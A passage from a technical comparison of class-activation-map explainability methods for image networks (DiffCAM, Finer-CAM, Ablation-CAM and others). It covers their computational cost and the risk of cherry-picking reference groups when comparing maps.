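| UNI | About 27 | About 26 | Gradients for weights and pixels | None | Step sizes, size of the alteration |
| DiffCAM | 1 plus 1 per reference image | 0 | Activations at one layer | Reference images | Reference group, layer |
| Difference between detected objects | 1 | 1 per object | Gradients and activations at one layer | None | Which detections count |
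| VAR with a gradient map | 1 | 1 per class | Gradients | None | Classes, temperature, threshold |

Contrasting class scores adds almost no computation, because the network computes every logit in the same forward pass and one backward pass can start from their difference. DiffCAM can reuse its reference features for later images. Ablation-CAM is the slow exception, taking 0.742 seconds per image on a ConvNeXt network in *Learn to Rank* (2026), compared with 0.019 seconds for Grad-CAM++.

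Choosing the rival or reference group can be a bigger problem than the extra computing. Finer-CAM's results depended heavily on the rival, and DiffCAM's on the reference group. Someone who tries several and keeps the cleanest map will probably end up with one that matches what they expected to see. A plain gradient map offers far fewer chances to do this, so for a fair comparison, testers have to fix the rival or reference group before anyone looks at the maps.
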